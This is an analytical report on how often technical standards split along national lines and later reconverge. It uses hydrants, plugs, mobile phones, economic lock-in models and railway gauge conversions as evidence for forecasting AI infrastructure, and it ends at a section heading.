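# How often technical standards split along national lines, how often they reconverge, and what that implies for AI infrastructure

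## What counts as a split standard, and what a base rate needs

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets separately made equipment or software work together. Examples include the thread on a bolt and the format of messages between computers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* sorts standards into measurement standards such as the metre, quality standards such as safety rules for boilers, and compatibility standards, which make one manufacturer's part fit another's. Only compatibility standards can leave two countries with equipment that does not work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites an estimate that a typical laptop implements between 250 and 500 compatibility standards.

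Governments have repeatedly backed their own standards to try to control a technology, and several now have similar ambitions for artificial intelligence. Any forecast depends partly on how often earlier attempts produced incompatible systems and how long those systems stayed incompatible. Both answers depend on what counts as a split, because people use words like "fragmentation" for anything from a railway carriage that cannot cross a border to a difference between two privacy laws.

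### What a standard does: the Baltimore fire

On 7 February 1904 a fire broke out in Baltimore's business district. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within a few hours and found that their hoses would not screw onto the city's hydrants. More companies came from New York, Philadelphia and other cities, but only some of their hoses fitted. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Seck and Evans (2004), in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*, trace the mismatch to the hydrant manufacturers, who had patented their own threads and diameters partly to keep competitors out. A 1904 survey found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the United States.

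In 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, an American safety body, set standard sizes for two connections, one for hoses (2.5 inches across with 7.5 threads per inch) and one for pumping engines (4.5 inches across with 4 threads per inch). Cities were slow to adopt them. By 1914 only 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns conformed, and a century after the fire just 18 of the 48 largest cities had hydrants that fully met the standard. Oakland still had 3-inch outlets in 1991, when a fire there killed 25 people and visiting engines with standard 2.5-inch couplings could not connect. The city replaced its hydrants afterwards. Most fire departments have settled for adapters, which are cheaper. Crews in Maryland near the Washington line, for instance, carry them to fit the capital's smaller pumper connection.

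The hydrants already in the ground, and the hoses that fit them, are an *installed base*, meaning the equipment and users already committed to a standard. Users or operators bear the *conversion cost* of replacing them. The slow uptake after 1905 was also partly due to a *network effect*, the benefit each user of a standard gets from other people using it. A town that bought the new couplings gained little in mutual aid until its neighbours had bought them too. An *adapter* is a device, service or piece of software that connects incompatible systems.

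Network effects can settle a contest between rival designs almost regardless of their technical merits. Katz and Shapiro (1994), in *Systems Competition and Network Effects*, explain that where people use compatible components together, popularity itself makes a product more valuable. Marukawa (2014), in *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*, gives the example of home video recorders in the 1980s. Neither VHS nor Betamax had an absolute technical advantage, but Betamax lost because more manufacturers made VHS machines and more films came out on VHS cassettes.

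Adapters weaken this pull towards a single winner. Farrell and Simcoe explain that with an adapter, each side can keep its own system and still use what the other offers, at some cost and perhaps with some loss of quality, without anyone paying for a complete changeover. But whoever controls the other system may be able to block the adapter. Atari built a converter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, and Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip that it put in each new game.

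### Sovereignty pressure and its two forms

*Sovereignty pressure* is a government's push for domestic control of a technology, or its denial of a technology to a rival, for reasons of security, industry or autonomy. The trouble in Baltimore is not an example, because manufacturers and city water departments caused it and no government was trying to control hydrant technology.

Current European definitions of technological sovereignty are milder than the word may sound. *Technology sovereignty* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2020), a report from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, defines it as the ability of a state or federation to provide the technologies it considers critical, or to obtain them from elsewhere without one-sided dependency. König, in *Vehicles of Sovereignty*, calls this probably the most sophisticated definition available. The European Commission's Tech Sovereignty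 Package of 3 June 2026 refers to the capacity to "control, switch, and scale" critical technologies, according to *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Needs Standards to Scale*, a statement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Switching suppliers is easier when they all follow one standard, so a government can pursue sovereignty in this sense and have good reason to avoid a standard of its own.

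Some governments build their own system. In 1991 Japan's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications took a design by the telephone company NTT, named it PDC, and made it the national standard for second-generation mobile phones, the first digital ones. According to Marukawa, the ministry then held seminars to promote PDC to operators elsewhere in Asia. China has gone further by planning standards for many technologies at once. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, describes a state-directed approach built on the "China Standards 2035" strategy, announced in 2018, and a national outline from 2021.

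The other form of pressure is denial, in which a government forbids its companies to supply a rival. The United States has done this to China since 2022 with its most advanced AI chips. Denial alone leaves the rival with older equipment or none. The standard splits only if the rival builds a replacement that does not work with the original, and the rival may well copy the original's interfaces so that existing software keeps running. A state that chose to build its own system can also drop the project if it becomes too expensive, whereas the target of a denial cannot return to the common equipment by its own decision. The cause of the pressure therefore belongs in the description of every case.

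### Incompatible technology and different laws

Countries often apply different rules to the same technology without the technology itself diverging. The World Bank describes how this happened with steam boilers in the nineteenth century. France set design requirements and sent state inspectors every year, while Britain long left factory boilers to their owners and to private insurers, who inspected up to five times a year. Between 1882 and 1892, about 2 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in Germany, compared with 20 in the United States. Yet a boiler raised steam equally well on either side of a border, and France had at first imported its high-pressure engines from Britain.

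*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) makes a similar distinction for the internet. Technical fragmentation means conditions in the underlying infrastructure that impede systems from fully interoperating and exchanging data, such as the incompatibility between IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer formats for internet addresses. Governmental fragmentation means policies that constrain or prevent certain uses of the network, such as a national ban on a website. The paper also lists commercial fragmentation, such as a company's closed platform.

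A practical test is whether the two systems would work together as soon as both governments repealed their rules. If they would, the divergence is legal. If somebody would still have to replace or adapt equipment or rewrite software, it is technical. The distinction affects how long a divergence lasts, since a parliament can end a legal one with a vote, while a technical one lasts at least until new equipment or an adapter arrives.

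Some cases involve both legal and technical barriers. The Europlug, a slim two-pin plug, fits sockets in most of continental Europe and most modern British shaver sockets, but British law does not permit the sale of appliances fitted with it, according to the *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017) from the REFIT Platform, a group that advised the European Commission on simplifying EU law. The only barrier with a shaver socket is legal, while an ordinary British wall socket also presents a physical barrier. Laws can also lead to technical splits. Drake and colleagues include among their governmental cases changes to network architecture or routing that keep data inside a territory. A law requiring such changes creates a technical split only once the equipment or software built to comply with it stops working with systems abroad.

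### Outcomes and the episode record

The unit of counting is the *episode*, meaning one technology, or one generation of a technology, that faces sovereignty pressure over its standard. An episode has four possible outcomes, which are easy to picture with a mobile phone.

| Outcome | Test | What a traveller with a phone would find |
|---|---|---|
| No split | Pressure was present, but equipment kept working across the border, or stopped working for less than five years | The phone works abroad |
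| Split | For at least five years, what companies make for one country's or bloc's system does not work on another's without an adapter | The phone does not work abroad |
| Bridged | The systems still differ underneath, but cheap adapters let most users cross | An affordable phone that handles both systems works in both places |
| Reconverged | One common standard has replaced the rival systems for new equipment | Any new phone works in both places, though an old one may not |

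An episode that ended in bridging or reconvergence still counts as a split in estimates of how often splits occur, because both can happen only after a split. The five-year minimum is a judgement. It excludes the short overlap of rival products that is common when a technology is new. A threshold of two or ten years would change some classifications.

The record for each episode gives the year and cause of the pressure, whether a split followed, the year of the first practical adapter, and the year of reconvergence or the words "still divided in December 2026". It lists the adapter and reconvergence dates separately because a split causes users little trouble once a cheap adapter is on sale, while manufacturers may go on making two versions of a product for decades.

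Japan's PDC is an easy case. The pressure dates from 1991, when the ministry wanted a unified national standard that Japanese industry could sell abroad. A split plainly followed. No operator outside Japan adopted PDC, and by the end of 2002 it had 56 million subscribers at home, while most of the world's digital phones used the European standard, GSM. Completing the record still requires finding the dates when particular phones and networks came into service, which takes research but little judgement.

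Household plugs are harder to classify. Marukawa counts fourteen types in use, based on data from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the world standards body for electrical equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Plugging Into New Electrical Standard Is Tough* (1994) gives a figure of fifty, presumably because it separates variants more finely. By either count, the sockets have been incompatible for far longer than five years. Travel adapters are cheap and easy to find, so "bridged" describes the present state fairly well. But a simple adapter changes only the shape of the plug, not the voltage, and the REFIT Platform warns against using one permanently because of the risk of accidents.

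It is unclear whether plugs count as an episode. According to EVS's *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets* (2025), an account by Estonia's national standards body, countries developed their own designs in the early twentieth century to meet local needs. Few people travelled abroad with appliances, so the designs diverged because compatibility mattered little. National interests did affect later attempts to agree on a common design. The Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *IEC 60906-1* dates the start of international work to the early 1930s and the publication of a universal design to 1986. The IEC (1986) recommended that design to any country needing a new or replacement system, but hardly any adopted it; Brazil and South Africa are the main exceptions. When the European standards bodies tried again in 1994, British plug makers protested that the proposal favoured their continental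 competitors, and German and Belgian makers opposed it too. "Everyone was in favor of the universal system, provided it was their own," the chairman of the IEC committee told the Los Angeles Times.

Those objections look a little like sovereignty pressure, although they came mostly from manufacturers. But by 1994 the sockets had been in the walls for decades, so the objections could only have prolonged the division, not caused it. Conversion cost probably did more to prolong it. The European committee had put the cost of a common system for its 18 member countries at $125 billion. In 2017 the REFIT Platform estimated that converting the EU would cost €100 billion and leave the old and new systems side by side for more than 75 years, and it advised against the change. Plugs therefore don't count as an episode. Like Baltimore's hydrants, though, they show that incompatible systems can arise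 without any government seeking control. Even if splits turn out to be common under sovereignty pressure, some of them might have happened without it.

### Base rates and reference classes

A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. The *reference class* is the set of cases the forecaster has chosen as comparable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments pressed for control over a standard in twenty episodes and a split followed in eight. The base rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. Now suppose a historian knows of all eight splits but only two of the twelve episodes without one. Although every case on the historian's list is genuine, the base rate calculated from it would be 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.

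Mistakes of this kind are easy to make because splits leave conspicuous evidence, such as border stations, adapters and decades of complaints, while a national standard that a ministry considered and dropped may leave only a file. The denominator has to include these dropped proposals, along with cases in which a government's wish for autonomy led it *towards* a common standard. Measurement in India after independence is an example of the latter. A 1950 survey found 143 different systems for measuring weight in rural areas. The government wanted a single national system without the colonial associations of British imperial units, and it adopted the metric system, which much of the world already used. India's choice would not enter a count of compatibility standards, because units of weight are not an interface between machines, but the same motive can lead governments to adopt common compatibility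 standards too.

Choosing the reference class is harder than the arithmetic. A narrow class, such as digital infrastructure contested by two great powers, closely resembles the AI case but has very few members, and broadening it brings in many poor comparisons. One sensible way to group cases is by the cost of conversion. Japan had nine major personal computer standards in the 1980s, and switching between them meant buying all one's hardware and software again. Even so, all but Apple's Macintosh disappeared once Microsoft's Windows spread in the mid-1990s. Computers wear out or become obsolete within years, while wall sockets last for generations. Marukawa also argues that progress in integrated circuits has cut the cost of switching between mobile phone standards to a minimum. If that is right, old cases with heavy fixed equipment will overstate how long a split in chip-based technology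 lasts.

Some splits have not ended, so only their minimum duration is known. Statisticians call these *censored cases*. Plugs, which fall outside the count, are an example. Their designs are still split more than ninety years after the IEC began work on a common one. An average over only completed splits would leave out the ones that have lasted longest, and so understate how long splits last.

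## Economic models of when networks share one standard

Network effects draw users towards a common standard, while conversion costs and attachment to a home-grown technology keep them apart. Economists have modelled these opposing forces since the 1980s. Their models can help in choosing a reference class by showing which conditions make a split last, but they cannot provide a base rate, because the modeller chooses the input values.

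### How an early lead decides the outcome

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no habit of keeping left or right. Drivers use both sides at first, until one side happens to get far enough ahead that everyone does better by joining it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one.

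In the formal model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and permanently choose one of two technologies. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents a later version of the model, which Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates with numbers. Users get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already adopted the technology they choose. While the two technologies are within 20 adopters of each other, each new user chooses the one they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20, even users who prefer B do better with A, so every later arrival chooses A, an outcome economists call *lock-in*.

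Before lock-in, A's lead moves up and down like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. That difference eventually crosses any fixed threshold, so if users keep arriving, one technology takes all new business with probability one. A small early subsidy can change which technology wins, but a subsidy has no effect after lock-in. This result requires the benefit to keep growing with adoption. If the benefit levels off, both technologies can survive. If extra users make a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, the market divides about evenly.

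### When each side wants its own standard

Unlike the drivers on the island, governments negotiating over a standard are few and can bargain. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that their disputes are mostly about who gains more. In his account, states disagree about which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and their interests and relative power explain the result. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), in which Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli present their book on private standard-setting organisations, puts less weight on power. It attributes a country's influence to how well its interested parties organise at home, not to its economic weight. Both accounts may be right, since Krasner's concerns bargaining between states and the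 other concerns private bodies.

A simple game captures the disagreement. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, describe it for firms, but it works equally well for countries. Each side earns a private benefit *b* from using its own technology, for instance through patent royalties, and a compatibility benefit *k* if both use the same one. With *b* = 1 and *k* = 2, the payoffs (Country 1's first) are:

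| | Country 2 adopts standard 1 | Country 2 adopts standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 adopts standard 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Country 1 adopts standard 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both countries prefer either common standard to a split, and once they have agreed on one, neither gains by leaving it. But each may hold out, hoping the other will give way. In one equilibrium, neither can predict the other's choice, and each picks its own standard with probability (*b* + *k*)/2*k*, here three quarters. They then end up incompatible five times out of eight and earn 1.5 each on average, less than the 2 that a country would get by agreeing to the other's standard.

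A split is harder to end when the private benefit is larger. With *b* = 3 and *k* = 2, each country does better with its own standard whatever the other does, so the split continues unless one compensates the other. Each gets 3 under a split, while a common standard gives 5 to the country whose standard is adopted and 2 to the other. The total is higher with a common standard, so a payment of between 1 and 2 from the first country to the second would leave both better off than under the split.

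With more players, a split can persist even when everybody would gain from ending it and nobody is holding out. Simcoe and Watson (2016), in *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering*, an earlier version that Google helped to fund, give an example with three players who each prefer a different standard. A player earns $2 for every player on its chosen standard, itself included, plus $3 if that standard is its favourite. When each player chooses its favourite, each earns $5. A player who switched alone to another's standard would earn only $4, so nobody switches, although a common standard would pay $9 to one player and $6 to each of the others. Simcoe and Watson call this outcome *splintering*. A bribe of $1.01 is enough to end it, because the first player to switch then gets $5.01, and the third can earn $6 by joining the other two. A standards body, or a player important enough for the rest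 to follow, can also end the split.

### Puffert's railway grid

Railway companies differ from Arthur's users in two ways. A line cares especially about the gauge, the distance between the rails, of the lines it connects to, and it can convert later if it is willing to pay. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, put both features into a computer simulation. It has 256 independent local lines on a 16-by-16 grid, and a line away from the edges has six neighbours. The lines appear in random order, although an empty site next to an existing line is ten times as likely to come next as an isolated one. Each new line chooses a broad or a narrow gauge, whichever has the higher value:

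V(G) = D(G) + E(G)

D(G) is the technical merit of gauge G in the opinion of the line's engineers. Opinions vary at random, so that the advantage a line sees in the narrow gauge falls anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5. E(G) is the benefit of exchanging traffic with other lines of the same gauge:

E(G) = μM(G) + νN(G)

Here M(G) is the number of immediate neighbours with gauge G, and N(G) is the number of lines in the connected network that the new line would join. The baseline values are μ = 1.0 and ν = 0.08, so a single neighbour is worth at least 1.08, about twice the largest possible difference in engineering opinion. A new line whose neighbours all have the same gauge therefore adopts that gauge.

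Once the grid is full, conversion begins. Engineering opinion no longer counts, and a line moves from its current gauge *c* to the alternative *a* only if the gain in traffic benefits exceeds the conversion cost C, which is 10 in the baseline:

E(a) − E(c) > C

In one run, construction ended with a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two separate narrow-gauge networks of 15 and 81. Consider a line on the edge of the 15-line network with three neighbours of each gauge. The neighbours cancel out, leaving only the sizes of the networks. If the line stays narrow it connects with 14 others, and if it converts it connects with 160:

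E(a) − E(c) = 0.08 × (160 − 14) = 11.68

That is more than 10, so the line converts. A line in the middle of the same network, with six narrow-gauge neighbours, would have no neighbours on its new gauge if it converted alone. It would lose 6 + 0.08 × 14 = 7.12, so it does not convert at first. Once enough of its neighbours have converted, its gain from converting exceeds the cost too, and conversion spreads inwards from the edge. In this run all 15 lines converted. A comparable edge line in the larger narrow-gauge network would have gained 0.08 × (160 − 80) = 6.4, which is less than the cost. Only one of those 81 lines converted, and the run ended with 176 broad-gauge lines and 80 narrow.

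Puffert got a very different result by shifting the range of engineers' preferences by only 0.0001. With that change, one early line was built to narrow gauge instead of broad. That line happened to connect the two narrow-gauge networks, the combined network outgrew its rivals, and every broad-gauge line eventually converted.

Puffert then ran the baseline 1,600 times. When construction ended, only 0.2 percent of runs had a single gauge across the whole grid. After conversion, 78.8 percent did. So nearly all the unification came from lines changing their gauge later, and the outcome is correspondingly sensitive to the cost of changing:

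| Setting | Runs ending with one standard |
|---|---|
| Zero conversion cost | 100% |
| Conversion cost of 5 | 91.2% |
| Baseline: conversion cost of 10 | 78.8% |
| Conversion cost of 15 | 46.7% |
| Four neighbours per line instead of six | 56.5% |
| 144 lines instead of 256 | 39.2% |
| Benefit of network size doubled | 96.3% |
| No benefit from network size | 1.0% |

The last row matters for any technology that people use mostly within their own region. If a line's choice of standard depends on its neighbours but not on the size of the wider network, the grid settles into about three blocks on average. Most lines can exchange traffic with the lines next to them, but hardly any grids reach a single standard.

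The 78.8 percent comes from a model, so it does not mean that four out of five real networks unify. Nobody measured the conversion cost of 10 on a real railway, and the model's grid has no mountains, cities or main routes. Simcoe and Watson's cases cannot provide a historical frequency either, because they are not a representative sample. Simcoe and Watson also knew of no systematic count of how many standards survive in markets with network effects.

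Another experiment tested whether a network can still change course when a better technology arrives. Puffert had the first lines all build in broad gauge, then gave every new line a strong preference for narrow gauge, equal to the benefit of five neighbours. When the change came after 64 lines, a quarter of the grid, narrow became the sole standard in 52.5 percent of runs. When it came after 72 lines, the share fell to 23.3 percent, and broad usually kept its lead. Puffert describes the process as locked in at 72 lines, although change was still possible, just much less likely. The exact threshold applies only to this grid. For governments, the results imply that a national alternative has a much better chance if it arrives before the existing standard is widely installed.

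### Why a group can gain when no member gains alone

At the end of the sample run, 80 narrow-gauge lines remained alongside a broad-gauge network of 176 lines. If an edge line with three neighbours of each gauge had converted alone, it would have gained access to the 176 broad-gauge lines but lost access to the other 79 narrow-gauge lines. Its net gain would have been 0.08 × (176 − 79) = 7.76, less than the conversion cost of 10. If all 80 lines had converted together, each would have kept its old partners and gained 0.08 × 176 = 14.08, more than the cost. In 1886, the 14 main railways in the southeastern United States that still used a variant gauge converted together in this way.

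Side payments can achieve the same result one line at a time. When the edge line converts, the 176 broad-gauge lines each gain a partner and the edge line's 79 former partners each lose one. The net benefit to these other lines is again 7.76. If they paid that amount to the converting line, its total gain would be 15.52, which exceeds its cost of 10. Puffert finds that, in practice, no more than a few connecting lines ever paid towards another line's conversion, and no coalition of all the railways on both sides ever formed. Organising one would have been expensive, and every member would have had a reason to let the others pay.

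Common ownership mattered far more. A company that owns lines of both gauges receives the gains from conversion on both and doesn't have to bargain with anyone, and many of the important conversions followed mergers or long leases. Governments rarely have this option, because one state's network normally can't buy another's. Puffert suggests that separate states may therefore be even worse than private firms at arranging worthwhile conversions. But a government that owns its whole national network can order a joint conversion that independent operators might never agree on.

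All of these arrangements fail if conversion costs too much. With the baseline benefits and two networks of equal size, even a coalition of every line on the grid could not justify a conversion cost above 20.4 per line.

### Adapters and switching costs

Adapters make a split less harmful, but Simcoe and Watson note that they can also make it last longer by reducing the reward for ending it. In Puffert's equation, if an adapter lets a line keep a share *r* of the traffic benefits across the break of gauge, the gain from converting shrinks to (1 − *r*) × [E(a) − E(c)]. An adapter that recovers 15 percent of the benefits would reduce the edge line's gain from 11.68 to below 10, and the line would keep its old gauge.

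Adapters also lower the stakes of the original contest. Marukawa expresses this as a formula:

Intensity of a standards war = F[(switching cost) × (expected market size)] × E

E equals 1 if network effects exist and 0 if they do not, and F is an unspecified function that rises with the product inside it. If customers can easily leave a standard, its owner cannot lock them in, and winning is worth little. Marukawa tests the idea on four generations of mobile phones and finds only a loose fit. The third generation had low switching costs but a hard-fought contest, which Marukawa attributes partly to governments and firms that had learned from the second. The ratings of intensity are also Marukawa's own judgements.

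The formula and the railway model give different results for low costs because they involve different kinds of cost. In Puffert's grid, zero conversion cost always leads to one standard. Marukawa uses household plugs to show that low switching costs can leave many standards in place, because nobody cares enough to fight over them. A traveller switches between plugs by buying an adapter for a few dollars, while converting a country means replacing its sockets. A technology with cheap adapters and expensive conversion is likely to remain split without causing much trouble, an outcome labelled "bridged" in the episode record. If replacing the equipment is cheap, reconvergence becomes much more likely.

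### The dispute over path dependence

A process is *path dependent* if its outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that this is common but deny that it usually indicates market failure. They distinguish three cases: an early choice may last without doing harm, it may turn out to be a mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time, or people may have failed to choose an alternative they knew was better and feasible. Only the last case, which they call third-degree path dependence, contradicts standard economics, and they consider it very hard to demonstrate.

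Their reason is that people who can foresee a bad outcome have an incentive to prevent it. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and improves slowly, while B starts at 4 and improves three times as fast. Everyone chooses A, although after 90 adoptions B would have been worth 31 and A only 19. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could sell below cost at first and recover the money later.

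Puffert replies that early railway builders lacked the foresight this argument requires. They expected to serve local traffic and did not know how valuable long-distance connections would become. Their choices affected costs for generations, whether or not anyone could have chosen better at the time. Puffert also concedes that later conversions were often the deliberate, profit-seeking corrections that Liebowitz and Margolis expect. But the claim that people end a split whenever doing so is worth the cost cannot be tested, because one can always attribute a surviving split to the cost of organising the change.

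Whether a split is a market failure matters little for estimating how long it will last, because an unavoidable mistake can last as long as an avoidable one. Foresight matters more. Puffert shows that railway companies would standardise immediately if they all knew the value of a connected network from the start. Governments now understand network effects well, so ignorance explains a new split less well than it explained the railway splits of the 1830s. A government that chooses a separate standard today probably knows much of what it will lose by doing so.

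### What changes when a state wants incompatibility

The railway model has no state that values incompatibility for itself. Puffert mentions two North American cases in which builders chose a gauge partly because it was different, in order to control regional traffic, but the simulation leaves this motive out. One way to include it is to add a term S, the value that a government places on staying separate:

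E(a) − E(c) > C + S

Suppose the 80 narrow-gauge lines belong to one government. Converting them together would gain 14.08 per line at a cost of 10, so the government would keep the split if S exceeded 4.08. Even free conversion (C = 0) would no longer guarantee a common standard, because the government would still refuse if S exceeded 14.08. A low conversion cost is therefore weaker evidence of early reconvergence when the motive is security than when it is commercial.

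S can also disappear much faster than C, for instance after a change of government or a treaty. If 80 independent operators had built narrow-gauge lines under government orders and the orders then lapsed, the operator of an edge line would again gain only 7.76 from converting, at a cost of 10. The split would therefore persist unless the operators converted together.

The two-player game changes similarly if *k* is negative for one side, meaning that compatibility harms it. When that side cares more about being different than about which technology it uses, the game has no stable outcome, because one player keeps trying to connect and the other keeps breaking the connection. Simcoe and Watson give the example of AOL, whose instant-messaging service was the largest of the 1990s. Microsoft and others tried to link their services to it and AOL blocked them, so the systems worked together only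 intermittently. In 2001 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that, after merging with Time Warner, AOL could offer advanced messaging services only if it gave others access to its user directory. A state that denies technology to a rival is in a position rather like AOL's, except that no regulator has authority over it.

A government may reject a common standard because it prefers its own technology or because it dislikes compatibility, and it can be difficult to tell which. Simcoe and Watson propose a test for firms that should also work for states, which is to watch how one side reacts when the other adopts its favoured technology. A government that wanted its own design to win will welcome the adoption, while one that wanted separation will change the design again. A side payment or a better adapter is unlikely to stop the second government unless it values the offer more than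 staying apart.

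## Converting fixed infrastructure: railway gauges

Track lasts for generations, and changing its gauge, the distance between the rails, means stopping traffic, moving rails and altering every locomotive and wagon that uses them. Many countries still have a *break of gauge*, a point where the gauge changes and ordinary trains cannot continue. Most of these breaks arose from the habits and opinions of engineers, though people often assume they were deliberate national barriers. In Britain and the United States, private companies made most of the choices. Railways are therefore weaker evidence about sovereignty pressure than they appear to be, but they show in detail how operators end a split in fixed equipment and what happens when they delay.

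### How the gauges came to differ

The most common railway gauge in the world, 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm), comes from coal lines near Newcastle, where George Stephenson had used a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, but added half an inch to give the wheels more room. According to Puffert, Stephenson gave no particular thought to which gauge was best, and a rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The Liverpool and Manchester was the first line designed entirely for steam locomotives, so engineers elsewhere copied it. Belgium, France, Austria and several German and Italian states adopted its gauge in the 1830s.

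American engineers copied the Stephenson gauge loosely. Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) quotes New York's railroad commissioners, who concluded in 1832 that the wheels "should be about five feet" apart. Engineers who had visited England introduced four gauges within a range of 3.5 inches. The promoters of one Ohio railway bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and laid their track at 4 feet 10 inches to fit it. Most of Ohio's later lines connected to that railway and used its gauge. In the South, most early lines used the Stephenson gauge, but Charleston's merchants promoted a route to the Mississippi that happened to use 5 feet. It reached Memphis in 1857, and other southern lines were built to match it.

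From the mid-1830s, some engineers chose broader gauges because they expected more powerful locomotives, a smoother ride and greater capacity. By the 1860s, improvements in locomotive design had removed most of that advantage, and engineers in mountainous or thinly populated places began to prefer narrow gauges, which allow tighter curves and so need fewer tunnels and bridges.

### Splits between companies

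Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway, west of London, with a gauge of 7 feet. He expected it to exchange little traffic with other railways, though many people have interpreted the choice as an attempt to monopolise the region. By 1845 the breaks of gauge had become a public issue. Parliament investigated and then restricted the spread of the broad gauge beyond the company's system. The company was also losing traffic and paying for *transshipment*, the transfer of cargo between trains.

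Even so, the Great Western Railway did not finish converting until 1892. It had acquired many Stephenson-gauge lines, and it laid a third rail on its main routes so that trains of both gauges could use them. A few short British lines with gauges of 5 feet or 5 feet 6 inches were not part of a larger network of the same gauge, and they converted as soon as the Stephenson network reached them.

By the 1860s, nine regions of North America each had their own standard gauge. Puffert measures this fragmentation by the average share of the continent's network that a train could reach without crossing a break of gauge. The index is the sum of the squares of each region's share of total mileage, so two equal regions would score 50.

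| Year | 1855 | 1865 | 1870 | 1875 | 1880 | 1885 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reachable (%) | 17 | 18 | 42 | 55 | 65 | 68 | 90 |

Growing shipments of Midwestern grain prompted railroads to start converting their gauges. By 1870 about half of the grain went east by rail, and it had to cross either Ohio or southwestern Ontario, where the gauge differed. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio in 1869 and brought the gauges together in stages. It first widened its own track by half an inch and narrowed the Ohio track by half an inch, which left differences small enough for trains to run on both. Several years later it narrowed the Ohio lines again.

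Moving the rails cost little compared with the value of a railway, because most of the original expense had gone into preparing the ground. Where spikes held the rails directly to wooden ties, a crew could pull out the spikes, move one rail over and drive in new spikes. In 1871, the Ohio and Mississippi Railroad spent an estimated $1,066 per mile to narrow its track from 6 feet, plus $5,060 per locomotive.

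Adapters had mixed effects. The Grand Trunk Railway in Canada tried cars with adjustable wheels from 1869, but they worked badly, and it soon decided to convert. The Erie Railroad completed a third rail along its main line in New York state in 1878, which let old broad-gauge locomotives run until they wore out. Adapters can prolong a split, but the Erie's third rail made conversion cheaper because more than 20 connecting companies could convert at their own pace over several years.

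### The southern conversion of 1886

By the early 1880s the South was the only large region that still had its own gauge. At the border, steam hoists lifted each car while workers exchanged its *bogies*, the wheel assemblies underneath. One car took a few minutes, but a full train could take much longer and might have to wait its turn. A car on mismatched bogies damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) reports that one southern railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on its breaks of gauge in 1885. This sum was 21 percent of the railway's net income and excluded the business lost to delays.

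Two large lines on the edge of the South converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors to follow. Most of the others belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which had set freight rates and divided traffic among its members since 1875. At its annual convention in July 1885, the members agreed to convert. The following February they fixed the date and chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the Stephenson gauge for trains to run on both. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May 1886. Over about 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track, and trains were running again by the evening of 1 June. The share of southern mileage compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

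Gross puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in today's money. The Cincinnati company's conversion cost about 1.6 times what its breaks of gauge had cost it each year, so it would have paid for itself in under two years, even without new traffic.

Gross also uses the cartel's records to measure how the common gauge affected trade. The data cover annual merchandise shipments on 52 routes, from four northern ports to 13 southern cities, for three years before the conversion and four years after it. Steamships had always bypassed the breaks of gauge, so they provide a comparison for the railways. Distance provides another, because a break adds the same cost to every journey and so matters most on short ones. The railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent on the shortest quarter of the routes and fell from 23 to 19 percent on the longest quarter, though the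 fall could easily be chance. For a 500-mile route, the estimates imply 50 percent more traffic by rail and 30 percent less by steamship. The effect disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles.

Customers gained better service but not lower prices. The few freight rates that changed in the following year went up slightly. Total shipments also did not grow faster on short routes than on long ones through 1890. This result is weaker, because the comparison would not show an increase shared equally by all routes, and merchants may have needed more than four years to respond. Investors evidently expected the railways to profit. By the end of June, shares of the Louisville and Nashville, the largest southern railway, had gained 17 percentage points more than expected from the movement of other railway shares.

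Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible by giving the railways a place to agree on a date and by keeping prices up, which let them recover the cost. In Gross's model, lines competing for the same traffic would have had to pass all their savings on to customers. The second point is harder to accept than the first, because railways in the rest of North America had already converted without this cartel. Gross concedes that the South might eventually have done so too, though perhaps later and less completely. Still, the case shows that operators can adopt a common standard quickly once someone can coordinate them, and that they may keep most of the gain.

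### Splits between governments

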